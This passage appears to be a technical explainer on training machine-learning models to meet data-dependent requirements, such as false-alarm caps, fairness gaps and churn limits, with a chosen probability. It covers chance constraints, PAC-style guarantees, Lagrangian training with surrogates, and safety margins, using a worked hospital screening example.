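# Training models to meet real-world requirements at deployment with a chosen probability

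## What it means for a requirement to hold with a chosen probability

Developers often train a machine-learning model to make as few errors as possible while keeping some other quantity within a limit. A lender may want a credit-scoring model to work about equally well for men and women. A company replacing an old model may want the new one to disagree with it on only a small fraction of cases, because sudden changes confuse users. These requirements are called data-dependent constraints because whether a model meets them depends on the people or cases it encounters, so inspecting the model alone is not enough to check them.

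The developer has only a sample of those cases. A model can stay within the limit on the sample and exceed it in use, and no finite sample removes this risk entirely. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) concede that no one can guarantee in general that undesirable behaviour will never occur, so they aim to prevent it with high probability. Several methods from statistics, operations research and machine learning let the developer choose that probability before training starts.

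The phrase "with 95% probability" is ambiguous. It can describe how reliably a training procedure produces an acceptable model, or what share of the cases the model later handles will turn out acceptably. A developer who confuses the two can end up with a guarantee about one when they needed the other.

### A cap on false alarms

A hospital wants a model that uses patients' records to flag those who may have a certain disease. Flagged patients get further tests, which cost money and carry some risk, so the hospital requires the model to flag at most 10% of healthy patients. For training, the hospital has records with known diagnoses, including 2,500 from healthy patients.

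The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and $Z$ is one patient's record, including the diagnosis. A loss function $f(\theta; Z)$ measures how badly the model does on a patient, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A constraint function $g(\theta; Z)$ measures how much a patient counts against the hospital's cap. For a healthy patient, $g$ is 0.9 if the model flags the patient and −0.1 if it does not; for a sick patient, $g$ is 0. If the model flags one healthy patient in ten, $g$ averages to zero, and if it flags more, the average is positive. The cap is therefore equivalent to requiring that the average of $g$ be at most zero.

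In the notation of Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, the problem that the hospital would like to solve is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[f(\theta; Z)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[g(\theta; Z)] \le 0.$$

Here $P_0$ is the distribution of all the patients whom the hospital might see, and $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}$ is the average over that whole population. In words: among all models that flag at most 10% of healthy people in the population, find the one with the smallest average loss. The condition on the right is an expected-value constraint. The hospital cannot solve this problem, because it does not know $P_0$. With its $n$ records $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ it can solve the sample version:

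$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(\theta; Z_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g(\theta; Z_i) \le 0.$$

This is sample-average training. The resulting model, $\hat\theta_n$ (the hat marks its dependence on the data), flags at most 250 of the 2,500 healthy patients on file. That does not establish that it satisfies $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[g(\hat\theta_n; Z)] \le 0$, which is what matters to the hospital.

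### How far a sample can stray

Suppose the records are independent draws from $P_0$, meaning that every patient comes from the same population and knowing one patient's record doesn't help predict another's. (A hospital that entered the same person five times would break this assumption.) Suppose also that someone fixed the model before looking at these records, and that its true false-alarm rate is exactly 10%. Among 2,500 healthy patients, the model will flag 250 on average, but rarely exactly 250.

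The standard error measures the typical gap between the rate in the sample and the true rate. For a yes-or-no outcome with true rate $p$ it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{2500}} = 0.006,$$

or 0.6 percentage points, which is 15 patients. Because $n$ sits under a square root, the hospital would need 10,000 healthy patients to halve it.

With samples this large, the gaps closely follow a normal distribution. A normal quantile converts a probability into a number of standard errors. For example, 95% of the curve lies below the point 1.645 standard errors above its centre, and by symmetry 5% lies more than 1.645 standard errors below it. So a model with a true rate of 10% will show a rate under 9.0% in about 5% of samples. The hospital should worry more about the opposite error, where a model with a true rate of 11% flags no more than 250 of the 2,500 and appears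 to meet the cap. This would happen in about 6% of samples. These figures are for a fixed model, but training picks the model by its performance on the same records, which makes the sample even less reliable.

### Probability over data sets, probability over patients

Imagine a thousand hospitals, each of which draws its own patients from the same population and runs the same training procedure on them. They end up with a thousand different models. Some of these meet the 10% cap in the population and some do not. The confidence level, written $1-\alpha$, is the probability that a hospital ends up with one that does. Xue and colleagues express their target as

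$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{P}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[g(\hat\theta_n; Z)] \le 0\right\} = 1-\alpha.$$

The inner average is over future patients, and the outer probability is over draws of the training data. The equality holds in the limit of large samples. The aim is an equality because a method that overshoots its confidence level is too cautious and may give up accuracy unnecessarily. The calibrated constraint, a tightened version of the sample constraint, is meant to achieve this equality. Thomas and colleagues instead require an inequality, $\Pr(g(a(D)) \le 0) \ge 1-\delta$, where $D$ is the data, $a$ is the training algorithm and $a(D)$ is the model it returns. Their $\delta$ is $\alpha$ here, and their $g$ is already a property of the whole model, such as its false-alarm rate minus 10%.

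They also point out that such a condition restricts which *algorithms* are acceptable, rather than which models. The 95% is the probability that the training procedure produces a model that meets the cap. Once the hospital has trained its model, the share of healthy people it flags is fixed at, say, 9.4% or 10.7%. About 50 of the thousand hospitals will have a model that breaks the cap. A hospital can't tell from the guarantee whether it is one of them, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far those 50 models exceed the cap.

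The other meaning takes the model as fixed and looks at individual cases, each of which either meets or violates some condition. A chance constraint requires that a case drawn at random from the population violate the condition with probability at most $\varepsilon$, a small number called the violation share. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2021), a survey of the field, gives 0.05 or less as the typical choice for cautious decision-makers. The constraint does not involve the training data, and the only randomness is in which case is drawn.

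### A limit on the average is a weak limit on bad cases

Suppose the hospital also scores the harm each patient suffers from follow-up tests, where 0 means no harm and anything above 1 is more than it would accept for any one patient. It requires mean harm to be at most 0.05. A model under which 96% of patients suffer no harm and 4% suffer harm of 1.25 meets this requirement, since 0.04 × 1.25 = 0.05. But the share of patients above the limit of 1 is then four times what a chance constraint with $\varepsilon$ = 1% would allow. More data would not help, because these figures describe the true population and contain no sampling error.

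When harm cannot be negative, the mean gives a crude bound. By Markov's inequality, the share of cases with harm of at least $t$ is at most the mean divided by $t$. For a mean of 0.05 and $t$ = 1.25, the bound is 4%, so the example above is the worst case at that level of harm. To conclude from Markov's inequality that at most 1% of patients suffer harm of 1 or more, the hospital would have to keep the mean at or below 0.01, which would also rule out plenty of models that cause mild harm to many people.

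If the quantity can be negative, even this bound fails. An expected-value constraint $\mathbb{E}[g] \le 0$ allows 99% of cases to have $g = 0.01$ if the remaining 1% have $g = -0.99$, because the good cases offset the bad ones in the average. A chance constraint has the opposite weakness, since it counts violations but ignores their size. If 1% of patients suffer harm of 100 and the rest suffer none, the 1% limit is met, but mean harm is 1, twenty times what the hospital wanted.

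For the false-alarm cap, a limit on the average is also a limit on the share of healthy patients who get flagged, because a flag is a yes-or-no event and the average of a yes-or-no quantity is a share. One can rewrite any chance constraint in the same way, as the requirement that the average of an indicator (1 if the case breaks the condition, 0 if it does not) is at most $\varepsilon$. Such averages are hard to optimise, so Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, replace the indicator with a more tractable function that is never smaller than it. Anything that satisfies the replacement constraint also satisfies the chance constraint, but the replacement is somewhat stricter than necessary.

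### From heating oil to learned models

Chance constraints are much older than the machine-learning problem. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that the idea came from planning work for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil when demand depended on the weather. The planners first treated the weather as an opponent in a game, but the resulting plans assumed foresight and hostility, which did not seem to describe weather accurately. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but a closer look showed that it had been unable to do so on several past occasions. The planners therefore wanted a way to express a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

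In *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, Geng and Xie (2019) count the 1958 heating-oil paper, *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, as the first chance-constrained program. Charnes and Cooper set out the general approach a year later in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. The classical form of the approach assumes that the distribution of the uncertain quantities is known, and the 1972 account includes this assumption in its definition of the problem.

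The calculation is simple when the uncertainty is normally distributed. Suppose winter demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10. A company that accepts running short in 5% of winters should stock 100 + 1.645 × 10, or about 116.5 units, where 1.645 is the 95th percentile of the standard normal distribution. Geng and Xie describe a more general version, a single constraint with normally distributed uncertainty, as perhaps the only special case of chance-constrained optimisation that is easy to solve.

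Now suppose the company estimates the mean from 25 past winters. The standard error is 10/√25 = 2 units, so the estimate could easily be 100 when the true mean is 102. In that case, a stock of 116.5 runs short in about 7% of winters. Whether the 5% limit holds now depends on which 25 winters the company happened to record.

A developer who trains a model is always in this second position. Xue and colleagues distinguish their problem from chance-constrained optimisation in two ways. Their constraint depends on an unknown distribution, whereas the usual set-up in that literature takes more as given, and they constrain an average and attach the probability to the training data. Thomas and colleagues likewise object that chance constraints require knowledge of the distribution behind the data, which users often lack. This is a fair description of the 1959 framework, but it was out of date for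 the field as a whole by 2017, because methods that work from samples alone had existed for about a decade. The older assumption has persisted, though. Ning and You (2019), in *Optimization under Uncertainty in the Era of Big Data and Deep Learning*, still write the generic problem with a known distribution before they turn to data-driven variants, and *A generalisation of the chance-constrained Charnes-Cooper approach* (2025) presents estimating parameters from samples as a departure from the usual practice.

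### Both probabilities at once

When a chance constraint has to rest on a sample, the two meanings of "with probability" end up nested in a single statement:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{data}}\Big\{\, \mathbb{P}_{Z}\big(\text{the case breaks the condition} \mid \text{data}\big) \le \varepsilon \,\Big\} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

For the hospital, the requirement might be that, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of patients suffer harm above 1. The 1% refers to patients, and the 95% refers to the data that went into the model. Nemirovski and Shapiro use this form when they ask how large a sample must be for the solution to satisfy the chance constraint with a stated confidence. In the bound that *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) quotes for one such method, the required sample size grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ but only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so reducing the share of violations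 takes many more samples than raising the confidence.

Statisticians have studied the nested form since the 1940s under the name "tolerance regions". Machine-learning researchers mostly call it a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) explains that "approximately" refers to $\varepsilon$ and "probably" to $\alpha$.

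Conformal prediction, a technique that outputs a set of possible answers for each case, usually comes with a weaker guarantee that is easy to mistake for this one. The set contains the right answer with, say, 90% probability, *on average over both the data and the new case*. Suppose half of the thousand hospitals end up with sets that contain the right diagnosis for 99% of their patients, and the other half with sets that contain it for 81%. The average is 90%, so the guarantee holds, even though half of the hospitals have a system that fails for 19% of patients, nearly twice the 10% they might expect. The nested form with $\varepsilon$ = 10% would rule this out at any confidence level above 50%.

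*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) notes that classical statistics distinguished the two kinds of guarantee, and *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) shows how to convert one into the other. A nested guarantee with violation share $\varepsilon$ and confidence $1-\alpha$ implies an averaged guarantee with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon + \alpha - \varepsilon\alpha$. For example, if $\varepsilon$ = 10% and $\alpha$ = 5%, the bound is 14.5%. This single figure doesn't show how much of the risk comes from an unlucky data set and how much from ordinary variation among patients.

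Even the nested form applies only to the population as a whole. If a fifth of healthy patients are 65 or older, a model that flags 10% of healthy patients overall might flag 5% of the younger group and 30% of the older group. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) describes the same problem for prediction sets, whose coverage for particular kinds of input can differ from the overall target. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can use finite data to guarantee the target for every possible input. A hospital that wants to limit false alarms among its older patients has to set a separate constraint for that group.

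## Writing the requirement as a constraint that training can use

A requirement usually starts as a sentence, such as "don't send too many healthy people for further tests". Before a training algorithm can use it, the hospital has to decide which patients count (healthy ones), what to measure for each one (whether the model flags the patient), what the limit is (10%), and whether the limit applies to an average or to each case. The false-alarm limit applies to an average, while a rule against serious harm to any patient applies to each case and usually becomes a chance constraint.

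These decisions determine the function $g$, whose average must be at most zero. It equals the measured quantity minus the limit for each patient who counts toward the requirement, and zero for everyone else.

### Four requirements, one record at a time

Suppose the hospital is replacing an older screening model and adds three requirements besides its cap. Women make up 60% of the patients on file and men 40%.

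| Requirement | Value of $g$ for one patient | Needs a diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| Flag at most 10% of healthy patients | Healthy and flagged: 0.9. Healthy and not flagged: −0.1. Sick: 0 | Yes |
| Flag at least 80% of sick patients (recall) | Sick and flagged: −0.2. Sick and missed: 0.8. Healthy: 0 | Yes |
| Disagree with the old model on at most 5% of patients (churn) | Models disagree: 0.95. Models agree: −0.05 | No |
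| Flag women at a rate at most 5 points above men's (demographic parity) | Flagged woman: 1.62. Flagged man: −2.55. Anyone else: −0.05 | No |

A model that never flags anyone meets the false-alarm cap, but the recall requirement rules it out. The recall constraint has its signs reversed because recall has a minimum instead of a maximum. If the disease is hard to detect, there may be no model that satisfies both limits, in which case the hospital will have to relax one.

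Churn needs no diagnoses, so the hospital can measure it on every record it has, but it counts corrected mistakes as well as new ones. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, therefore also propose limiting "loss-only" churn, which counts a change only where the old model was right. They tested this on a Google system that discards irrelevant search results. The old classifier made errors on 39.7% of test cases, and a new one trained without constraints made errors on 27.6%. But in the worst of ten regions, the new classifier exceeded the 5% limit on lost correct answers by 32 percentage points. Training with the constraint cut the excess to 1.3 points, and the error rate was 32.4%.

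Demographic parity compares how often the model flags each group, whether or not its members are sick. That may suit a bank that has to lend to different groups at equal rates. It suits the hospital less well, because if the disease is more common among women, equal flag rates mean missing more sick women or flagging more healthy men. "Equal opportunity" instead compares recall between the groups. Under either requirement, the hospital needs a second constraint with men and women swapped, or the model could flag men far more often than women.

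### Why gaps between groups need an approximation

A group's rate is a ratio of two averages. Write $F$ for 1 if the model flags the patient and 0 otherwise, and $H$ for 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 otherwise. The cap is then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F H]}{\mathbb{E}[H]} \le 0.1, \qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[H\,(F - 0.1)\big] \le 0.$$

Multiplying both sides by the denominator turns the ratio into a single average, and nothing is lost. Recall works the same way. The parity gap doesn't, because it has two different denominators. With $W$ and $M$ marking women and men, the requirement is

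$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F W]}{\mathbb{E}[W]} - \frac{\mathbb{E}[F M]}{\mathbb{E}[M]} \le 0.05.$$

Multiplying through here would leave products of averages, which one cannot compute as an average over single records. A simple way out is to replace $\mathbb{E}[W]$ and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ with the shares on file:

$$g(\theta; Z) = F\left(\frac{W}{0.6} - \frac{M}{0.4}\right) - 0.05.$$

This is where the 1.62 and −2.55 in the table come from. The approximation ignores the error in 0.6 and 0.4, which are also estimates. With 500 records, the estimated share of women could easily be off by two points. If the true share is 62% and the model flags exactly 30% of each group, the formula gives population rates of 31% for women and 28.5% for men. It therefore shows a gap of 2.5 points when there is none.

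Treating the shares as exact also distorts the estimated sampling error. For two groups of equal size, each flagged at a 50% rate, it overstates the standard error of the gap by about 41%, so a safety margin based on that figure will be too large.

Precision, the share of flagged patients who are actually sick, is even more awkward to constrain because its denominator changes with the model. Cotter and colleagues multiply through by the number of flags, so that a minimum of 50% becomes "true positives minus half of all flags must be at least zero". They warn that the same small breach of this version can correspond to very different levels of precision. A shortfall of ten true positives gives a precision of 40% for a model that flags 100 patients and 49% for one that flags 1,000. It is also hard to predict how well a precision constraint will hold on new data, since the expected value of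 a ratio is not the ratio of the expected values.

### A worked translation: the four-fifths rule

US employment guidelines contain a numerical requirement. Under them, federal agencies compare the rates at which an employer selects applicants of each race, sex or ethnic group, and generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024).

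The population is the applicants, the measured quantity is selection, and the limit is a ratio of 0.8 between group averages. If $r_j$ is the selection rate of group $j$, the constraint is

$$0.8\, r_k - r_j \le 0 \quad \text{for every ordered pair of groups } j, k.$$

A developer needs every pair because the group with the highest rate can change during training. The guidelines list five racial and ethnic groups and two sexes, which makes 22 constraints. Each is a difference between two rates, so it needs the same approximation as the parity gap.

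Xue and colleagues restate the rule for classifiers so that it compares minority groups with the majority group. This changes the requirement slightly, because the majority group doesn't always have the highest rate.

A limit on the ratio between rates also permits larger gaps when the rates are higher. When the highest rate is 10%, the rule allows a gap of 2 points, and when it is 50%, a gap of 10. Cotter and colleagues warn that if each group's false-alarm rate may be up to 125% of the overall rate, the training algorithm can satisfy the constraint by raising false alarms for everyone. In their experience, a limit on the difference between rates more often gives reasonable models.

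The constraint is also much more rigid than the guidelines. Suppose an employer selects half of one group and 19 of 50 applicants from another. The ratio is 0.76, and one more selection would bring it to 0.80. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a ratio of 0.80 or more may count if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice. According to Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI*, the EEOC has also cautioned that an employer whose hiring algorithm meets the four-fifths rule may still be breaking the law.

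The rule's official status is changing. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), on October 16, 2026, the agency submitted for White House review a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with a planned effective date in January 2027. Employers could still face disparate impact claims, because that liability comes from the Civil Rights Act itself. The calculation is also likely to remain in use. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) notes that the same statistics can serve as evidence of intentional discrimination.

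### How training enforces a constraint

The simplest way to discourage false alarms is to add a penalty for them to the loss. But the developer then has to guess the penalty's weight, and with several penalties, the right weight for each depends on the others. A constraint, such as Cotter and colleagues' example of requiring 80% recall in India, means the same thing whether the model has one constraint or a hundred.

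Training algorithms usually enforce constraints by adjusting the penalty weight automatically. They work with the Lagrangian,

$$L(\theta, \lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(\theta; Z_i) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g(\theta; Z_i), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where the weight $\lambda$ is called the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm alternates between two updates. It changes $\theta$ to reduce $L$ with $\lambda$ held still, and then it changes $\lambda$ in proportion to the violation:

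$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g(\theta; Z_i)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Some algorithms take one small step in $\theta$ each time, while Xue and colleagues minimise over $\theta$ before every change to $\lambda$.

For example, suppose $\lambda$ starts at zero and the model flags 14% of healthy patients. The average of $g$ over healthy patients is then 0.04, so with $\eta$ = 5 the multiplier rises to 0.2. Training now penalizes false alarms, and the next model flags 12%, which raises $\lambda$ to 0.3. If the rate then drops to 9%, $\lambda$ falls to 0.25. When the process works, it settles at a model that flags 10%, or at $\lambda$ = 0 if the model meets the cap without a penalty. If $\lambda$ settles at 0.25, tightening the cap from 10% to 9% would raise the average loss by about 0.0025, or 25 extra errors per 10,000 patients if the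 loss counts errors.

The process doesn't always settle. If the loss and the constraint are convex (bowl-shaped) in $\theta$, then under general conditions there is a model and a multiplier at which neither update changes anything. With neural networks they aren't convex, and training can swing back and forth between models that are too strict and models that are too lax. Cotter and colleagues therefore return a random mixture of models from the training run, and prove that a mixture of at most $m+1$ models is enough for $m$ constraints. With one cap, the hospital might use a model that flags 8% of healthy patients two-thirds of the time and one that flags 14% the rest of the time, for an average of 10%. The same patient could then get different answers on different days, which a hospital may find hard to defend. Picking the single best model from the run instead has no theoretical guarantee,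 but it did reasonably well in their experiments.

### Counts have no useful gradient

A second problem affects even simple models. The $\theta$ update uses gradients, which measure how $L$ responds to a tiny change in each parameter. Suppose the model gives each patient a score $s$ and flags those with $s \ge 0$. That change might move a patient's score from −0.300 to −0.299, which leaves the patient unflagged and the number of false alarms the same, so the gradient of that number is zero. The number changes only when a score crosses zero, where it jumps and has no gradient. The constraint therefore gives the model update no direction to move in, however large $\lambda$ gets.

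The usual solution is to replace the count with a surrogate, a smoother function of the score. Two common surrogates are the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and the hinge, $\max(0, 1+s)$.

The hinge is never smaller than the count, so a model that meets the cap on the hinge also meets the cap on the count. But the hinge keeps growing with the score. If a model flags 8 of 100 healthy patients with a score of 1 each, and the rest score below −1, the actual false-positive rate is 8%. The hinge counts each flagged patient as 2, so its average is 16%, and the algorithm will keep tightening a model that already complies.

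The sigmoid stays between 0 and 1 and so tracks the count more closely for extreme scores. Near zero, it can underestimate the flagged rate. If the model flags 15 of the 100 patients with scores of 0.2 and gives the other 85 scores of −4, the sigmoid average is 9.8%, so the cap would appear to be met during training even though the true rate is 15%. The sigmoid is also nearly flat far from zero, so it barely changes the scores of patients whom the model flags with great confidence.

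Neither surrogate is safe to use on its own. In one of Cotter and colleagues' experiments, a model had to predict which bank customers would sign up for a product, and to predict sign-ups at similar rates across five age groups. After training with the hinge, the last model of the run gave the same answer for every customer, which satisfies parity but doesn't help identify who will sign up.

### Using the true count where it is possible

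The $\theta$ update needs the gradient of the constraint, but the $\lambda$ update needs only its value. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) builds a method on this difference, which Cotter and colleagues develop further under the name "proxy-Lagrangian". In its simplest form, the model update reduces

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(\theta; Z_i) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \tilde g(\theta; Z_i),$$

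where $\tilde g$ is the surrogate, while the multiplier update uses the original $g$. For the 8 patients flagged above, the hinge still indicates which way to move, but $\lambda$ now falls, because the true rate is under 10%. For the 15 patients whom the sigmoid undercounts, $\lambda$ rises until the real count comes down.

Cotter and colleagues have no proof for this simple form, though they found that it works well in practice. The version with a proof uses a more elaborate multiplier update, requires a surrogate that is never smaller than the count (true of the hinge but not the sigmoid), and returns a mixture of models. The proof also assumes that every step finds a nearly optimal $\theta$, which nobody can ensure for a neural network. Under these conditions, the mixture comes close to satisfying the real constraint on the training data. Its loss is nearly as low as that of the best model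 that satisfies the *surrogate* constraint, so the theorem doesn't guarantee better accuracy than using the hinge alone, and any gain has to be shown by experiment.

The true-count mixture often did better than the hinge mixture on the training data. One Google task was to decide whether two listings describe the same business, with at least 95% recall in each of 16 countries among other requirements. Both mixtures met the constraints in training, but the error rate was 17.5% for the true-count mixture and 24.1% for the hinge mixture. In another task, the model had to be at least as accurate as its predecessor in each of ten regions. The true-count mixture met this requirement in training, while the hinge mixture fell short by 1.8 points in the worst region even in training, about as much as a model trained with no constraints.

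On the test set for the business-listing task, however, the true-count mixture broke its worst constraint by 9.0 points, and the hinge mixture by only 2.8. Meeting a constraint exactly in training leaves no room for sampling error, and the hinge happened to leave some because it was stricter than necessary.

### Where the translation goes wrong

A developer can recount the actual flags to catch a surrogate that undercounts. A wrong label is harder to catch, because the recount uses the same label. Suppose the hospital's records treat everyone without a diagnosis as healthy, and 100 of the 2,500 "healthy" patients are really sick. If the model flags 80 of those 100 and 170 of the other 2,400, its recorded false-alarm rate is 10%, but its true rate is 170 out of 2,400, or 7.1%. Tightening the limit further could make the model miss sick people it now finds, and more records with the same flaw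 wouldn't help. The same problem arises with text, where a learned cost model often judges whether a reply is harmful.

One partial remedy is to collect a small set of better labels and apply the constraint to those examples. Cotter and colleagues tried this on a Google task with about 71,000 noisy training examples and 1,814 that experts had labelled carefully. The target was an error rate of 33% on the expert set. A model trained only on the noisy data had an error rate of 36% on the expert set and 35% on noisy test data. Training only on the expert set raised the error rate on the noisy test data to 39%. Training on the noisy data with a constraint on the expert set met the target, with an error rate of about 36% on the noisy test data. The 33% was measured on the same expert examples that the constraint used, so the error rate on new examples may be somewhat higher.

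Small groups can cause a different failure, in which gains on the training data don't carry over to new data. In an experiment on predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, Cotter and colleagues required recall in each of four groups to be at least 95% of overall recall. The true-count mixture cut the worst violation in training from 8.0 points to 1.8, but on the test set it was 5.6 points, the same as with no constraint. They attribute this partly to the group of Black high earners, which had only 345 training examples, 42 for validation and 179 for testing. If recall is about 50%, the requirement allows a shortfall of 2.5 points, while the standard error is 2.7 points for 345 people and 7.7 points for 42. Even with the training data, one could barely distinguish a model that met the requirement from one that didn't.

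The hospital would face the same problem if it capped false alarms separately for a group with 40 healthy patients on file, where the standard error at a 10% false-alarm rate is 4.7 points. It can reduce the problem by comparing each group with the overall rate instead of with every other group, since the overall rate comes from more data. For churn and demographic parity, it can also add records without diagnoses. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) update the multipliers and the model on separate records, so that the model can't satisfy the constraint merely by fitting the records used to check it.

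## Why a constraint met in training fails in use, and what margins repair

If the cap on false alarms restricts the hospital's model, sample-average training gives the hospital only about an even chance of meeting the cap among future patients. More data makes violations smaller but doesn't improve that chance. To improve it, the hospital has to train against a stricter limit than the one it cares about, and it is hard to decide how much stricter.

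### A coin flip at the limit

Suppose that without a cap, the hospital's most accurate model would flag 14% of healthy patients. Training under the cap reduces false alarms only as far as the cap requires, because each further reduction lowers accuracy. The trained model therefore flags 250 of the 2,500 healthy patients on file, which is exactly the limit. A constraint that holds a model at its limit is called binding.

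The model's false-alarm rate in use will be above 10% if the healthy patients on file happen to be a little easier to recognise as healthy than those in the population, and below 10% if they happen to be harder. The two cases are about equally likely, so of a thousand hospitals that train this way, about 500 will end up with a model that breaks the cap.

To derive this, write $G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[g(\theta; Z)]$ for the true value of the constraint and $G_n(\theta)$ for its average on the training data. For the trained model,

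$$G(\hat\theta_n) = G_n(\hat\theta_n) - \big[G_n(\hat\theta_n) - G(\hat\theta_n)\big].$$

The first term on the right is zero, because training stops at the limit. The bracket is the sampling error. As the data grow, $\hat\theta_n$ approaches $\theta^\star$, the solution of the population problem, and the bracket behaves like the sampling error of that one fixed model. By the central limit theorem, this error is approximately normal with mean zero. Xue and colleagues prove a general result that, for sample-average training, reduces to

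$$\sqrt{n}\;\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[g(\hat\theta_n; Z)] \;\to\; \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ \mathrm{Var}_{P_0}[g(\theta^\star; Z)]\big).$$

A normal distribution centred at zero has half its weight above zero, so the probability of meeting the true constraint approaches one half. The loss function helps determine which model the hospital gets, but it enters the limit only through $\theta^\star$, so it doesn't affect this probability.

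For the hospital, the standard deviation is the 0.6 points calculated earlier. About 160 of the thousand hospitals would have a true rate above 10.6%, and about 50 would have one above 11%. If each hospital had 250,000 healthy patients on file instead of 2,500, about 500 would still break the cap, but only about 50 would exceed 10.1%. Whether that is good enough depends on whether 10% is a rough target or a strict limit.

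Xue and colleagues checked the result on the Adult data set, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They treated the full data set as the population, so they could calculate the true value of the constraint, and drew 100 training sets from it. The constraint limited the gap between the rates at which a logistic regression predicted high incomes for men and for women. Sample-average training produced models that violated the true constraint about half the time.

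The chance of meeting every requirement falls as more constraints bind. Suppose the hospital's recall requirement binds as well. No patient is both healthy and sick, so the two sampling errors come from different people and are uncorrelated. In large samples, the hospital meets both requirements only about a quarter of the time.

### When the odds are better or worse than even

A slack constraint, meaning one that doesn't bind, is much safer. If the hospital's most accurate model flags only 8% of healthy patients even without the cap, the cap is 3.7 standard errors away, and the trained model will almost always comply. Xue and colleagues show that with enough data, the constraints that bind in training are almost certainly the ones that bind in the population, and that only those affect the odds of compliance.

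A flexible model can have a less than even chance of meeting the requirement in use. The one-half result assumes a model with a fixed number of parameters and a growing amount of data, which leaves little room for overfitting. It also assumes that the population problem has a single best solution and that $f$ and $g$ are smooth. A large neural network trained on a few thousand records is far from these conditions. It can reduce its false alarms in the training data by learning something true about healthy people or by memorising individual patients. Suppose a network would flag 14% of healthy people in the population, and so about 350 of the 2,500 in the training data, but has memorised 100 of those 350 as healthy. It then flags only 250 of the 2,500, so its measured rate is 10% while its true rate is still 14%.

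Even mild overfitting makes meeting the cap much less likely. If memorisation lowers the measured rate by one percentage point, the true rates of the thousand hospitals centre on 11% instead of 10%, and only about one hospital in twenty meets the cap.

In one experiment in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers*, Cotter and colleagues trained a neural network on 4,110 records from COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend. They limited how far the network's recall in each of four overlapping groups could exceed its overall recall. Without the constraint, the network exceeded the worst of the four limits by 0.4 points in training and by 4.6 points on test data. With the constraint, it met every limit in training with 0.5 points to spare, but exceeded the worst one by 3.8 points on test data.

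These are averages over 100 runs, so they don't show how often the network failed. The worst of four groups also tends to show some violation by chance. But the network's error rate rose from 21.6% in training to 35.3% on test data, which suggests that overfitting caused much of the violation.

### A margin that covers every model

The obvious repair is to train against a stricter limit. With a margin $\epsilon_n$, the training constraint becomes

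$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g(\theta; Z_i) + \epsilon_n \le 0.$$

How large must $\epsilon_n$ be for 95% confidence? Consider first a single model that someone fixed before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average can stray, using only the range of the quantity and the number of records:

$$\mathbb{P}\{\text{true rate} - \text{measured rate} \ge t\} \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

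Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with $n$ = 2,500 gives $t = \sqrt{\ln 20 / 5000} = 0.0245$. The hospital should accept the model only if its measured rate is at most about 7.6%, or 188 flagged patients.

This is safe but stricter than necessary. A model with a true rate just over 10% would show a rate that low in well under one sample in 10,000, although the hospital was willing to accept one in 20. The gap arises partly because the inequality has to hold for every possible rate, including 50%, where sampling error is greatest, and partly because it has to hold for every sample size without relying on the normal approximation.

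Training makes the problem harder, because it chooses among many models after seeing the data. To be safe whichever model it picks, the margin has to cover the largest sampling error among all of them:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big\{\sup_{\theta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[g(\theta; Z)] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g(\theta; Z_i)\Big) > \epsilon_n\Big\} \le \alpha.$$

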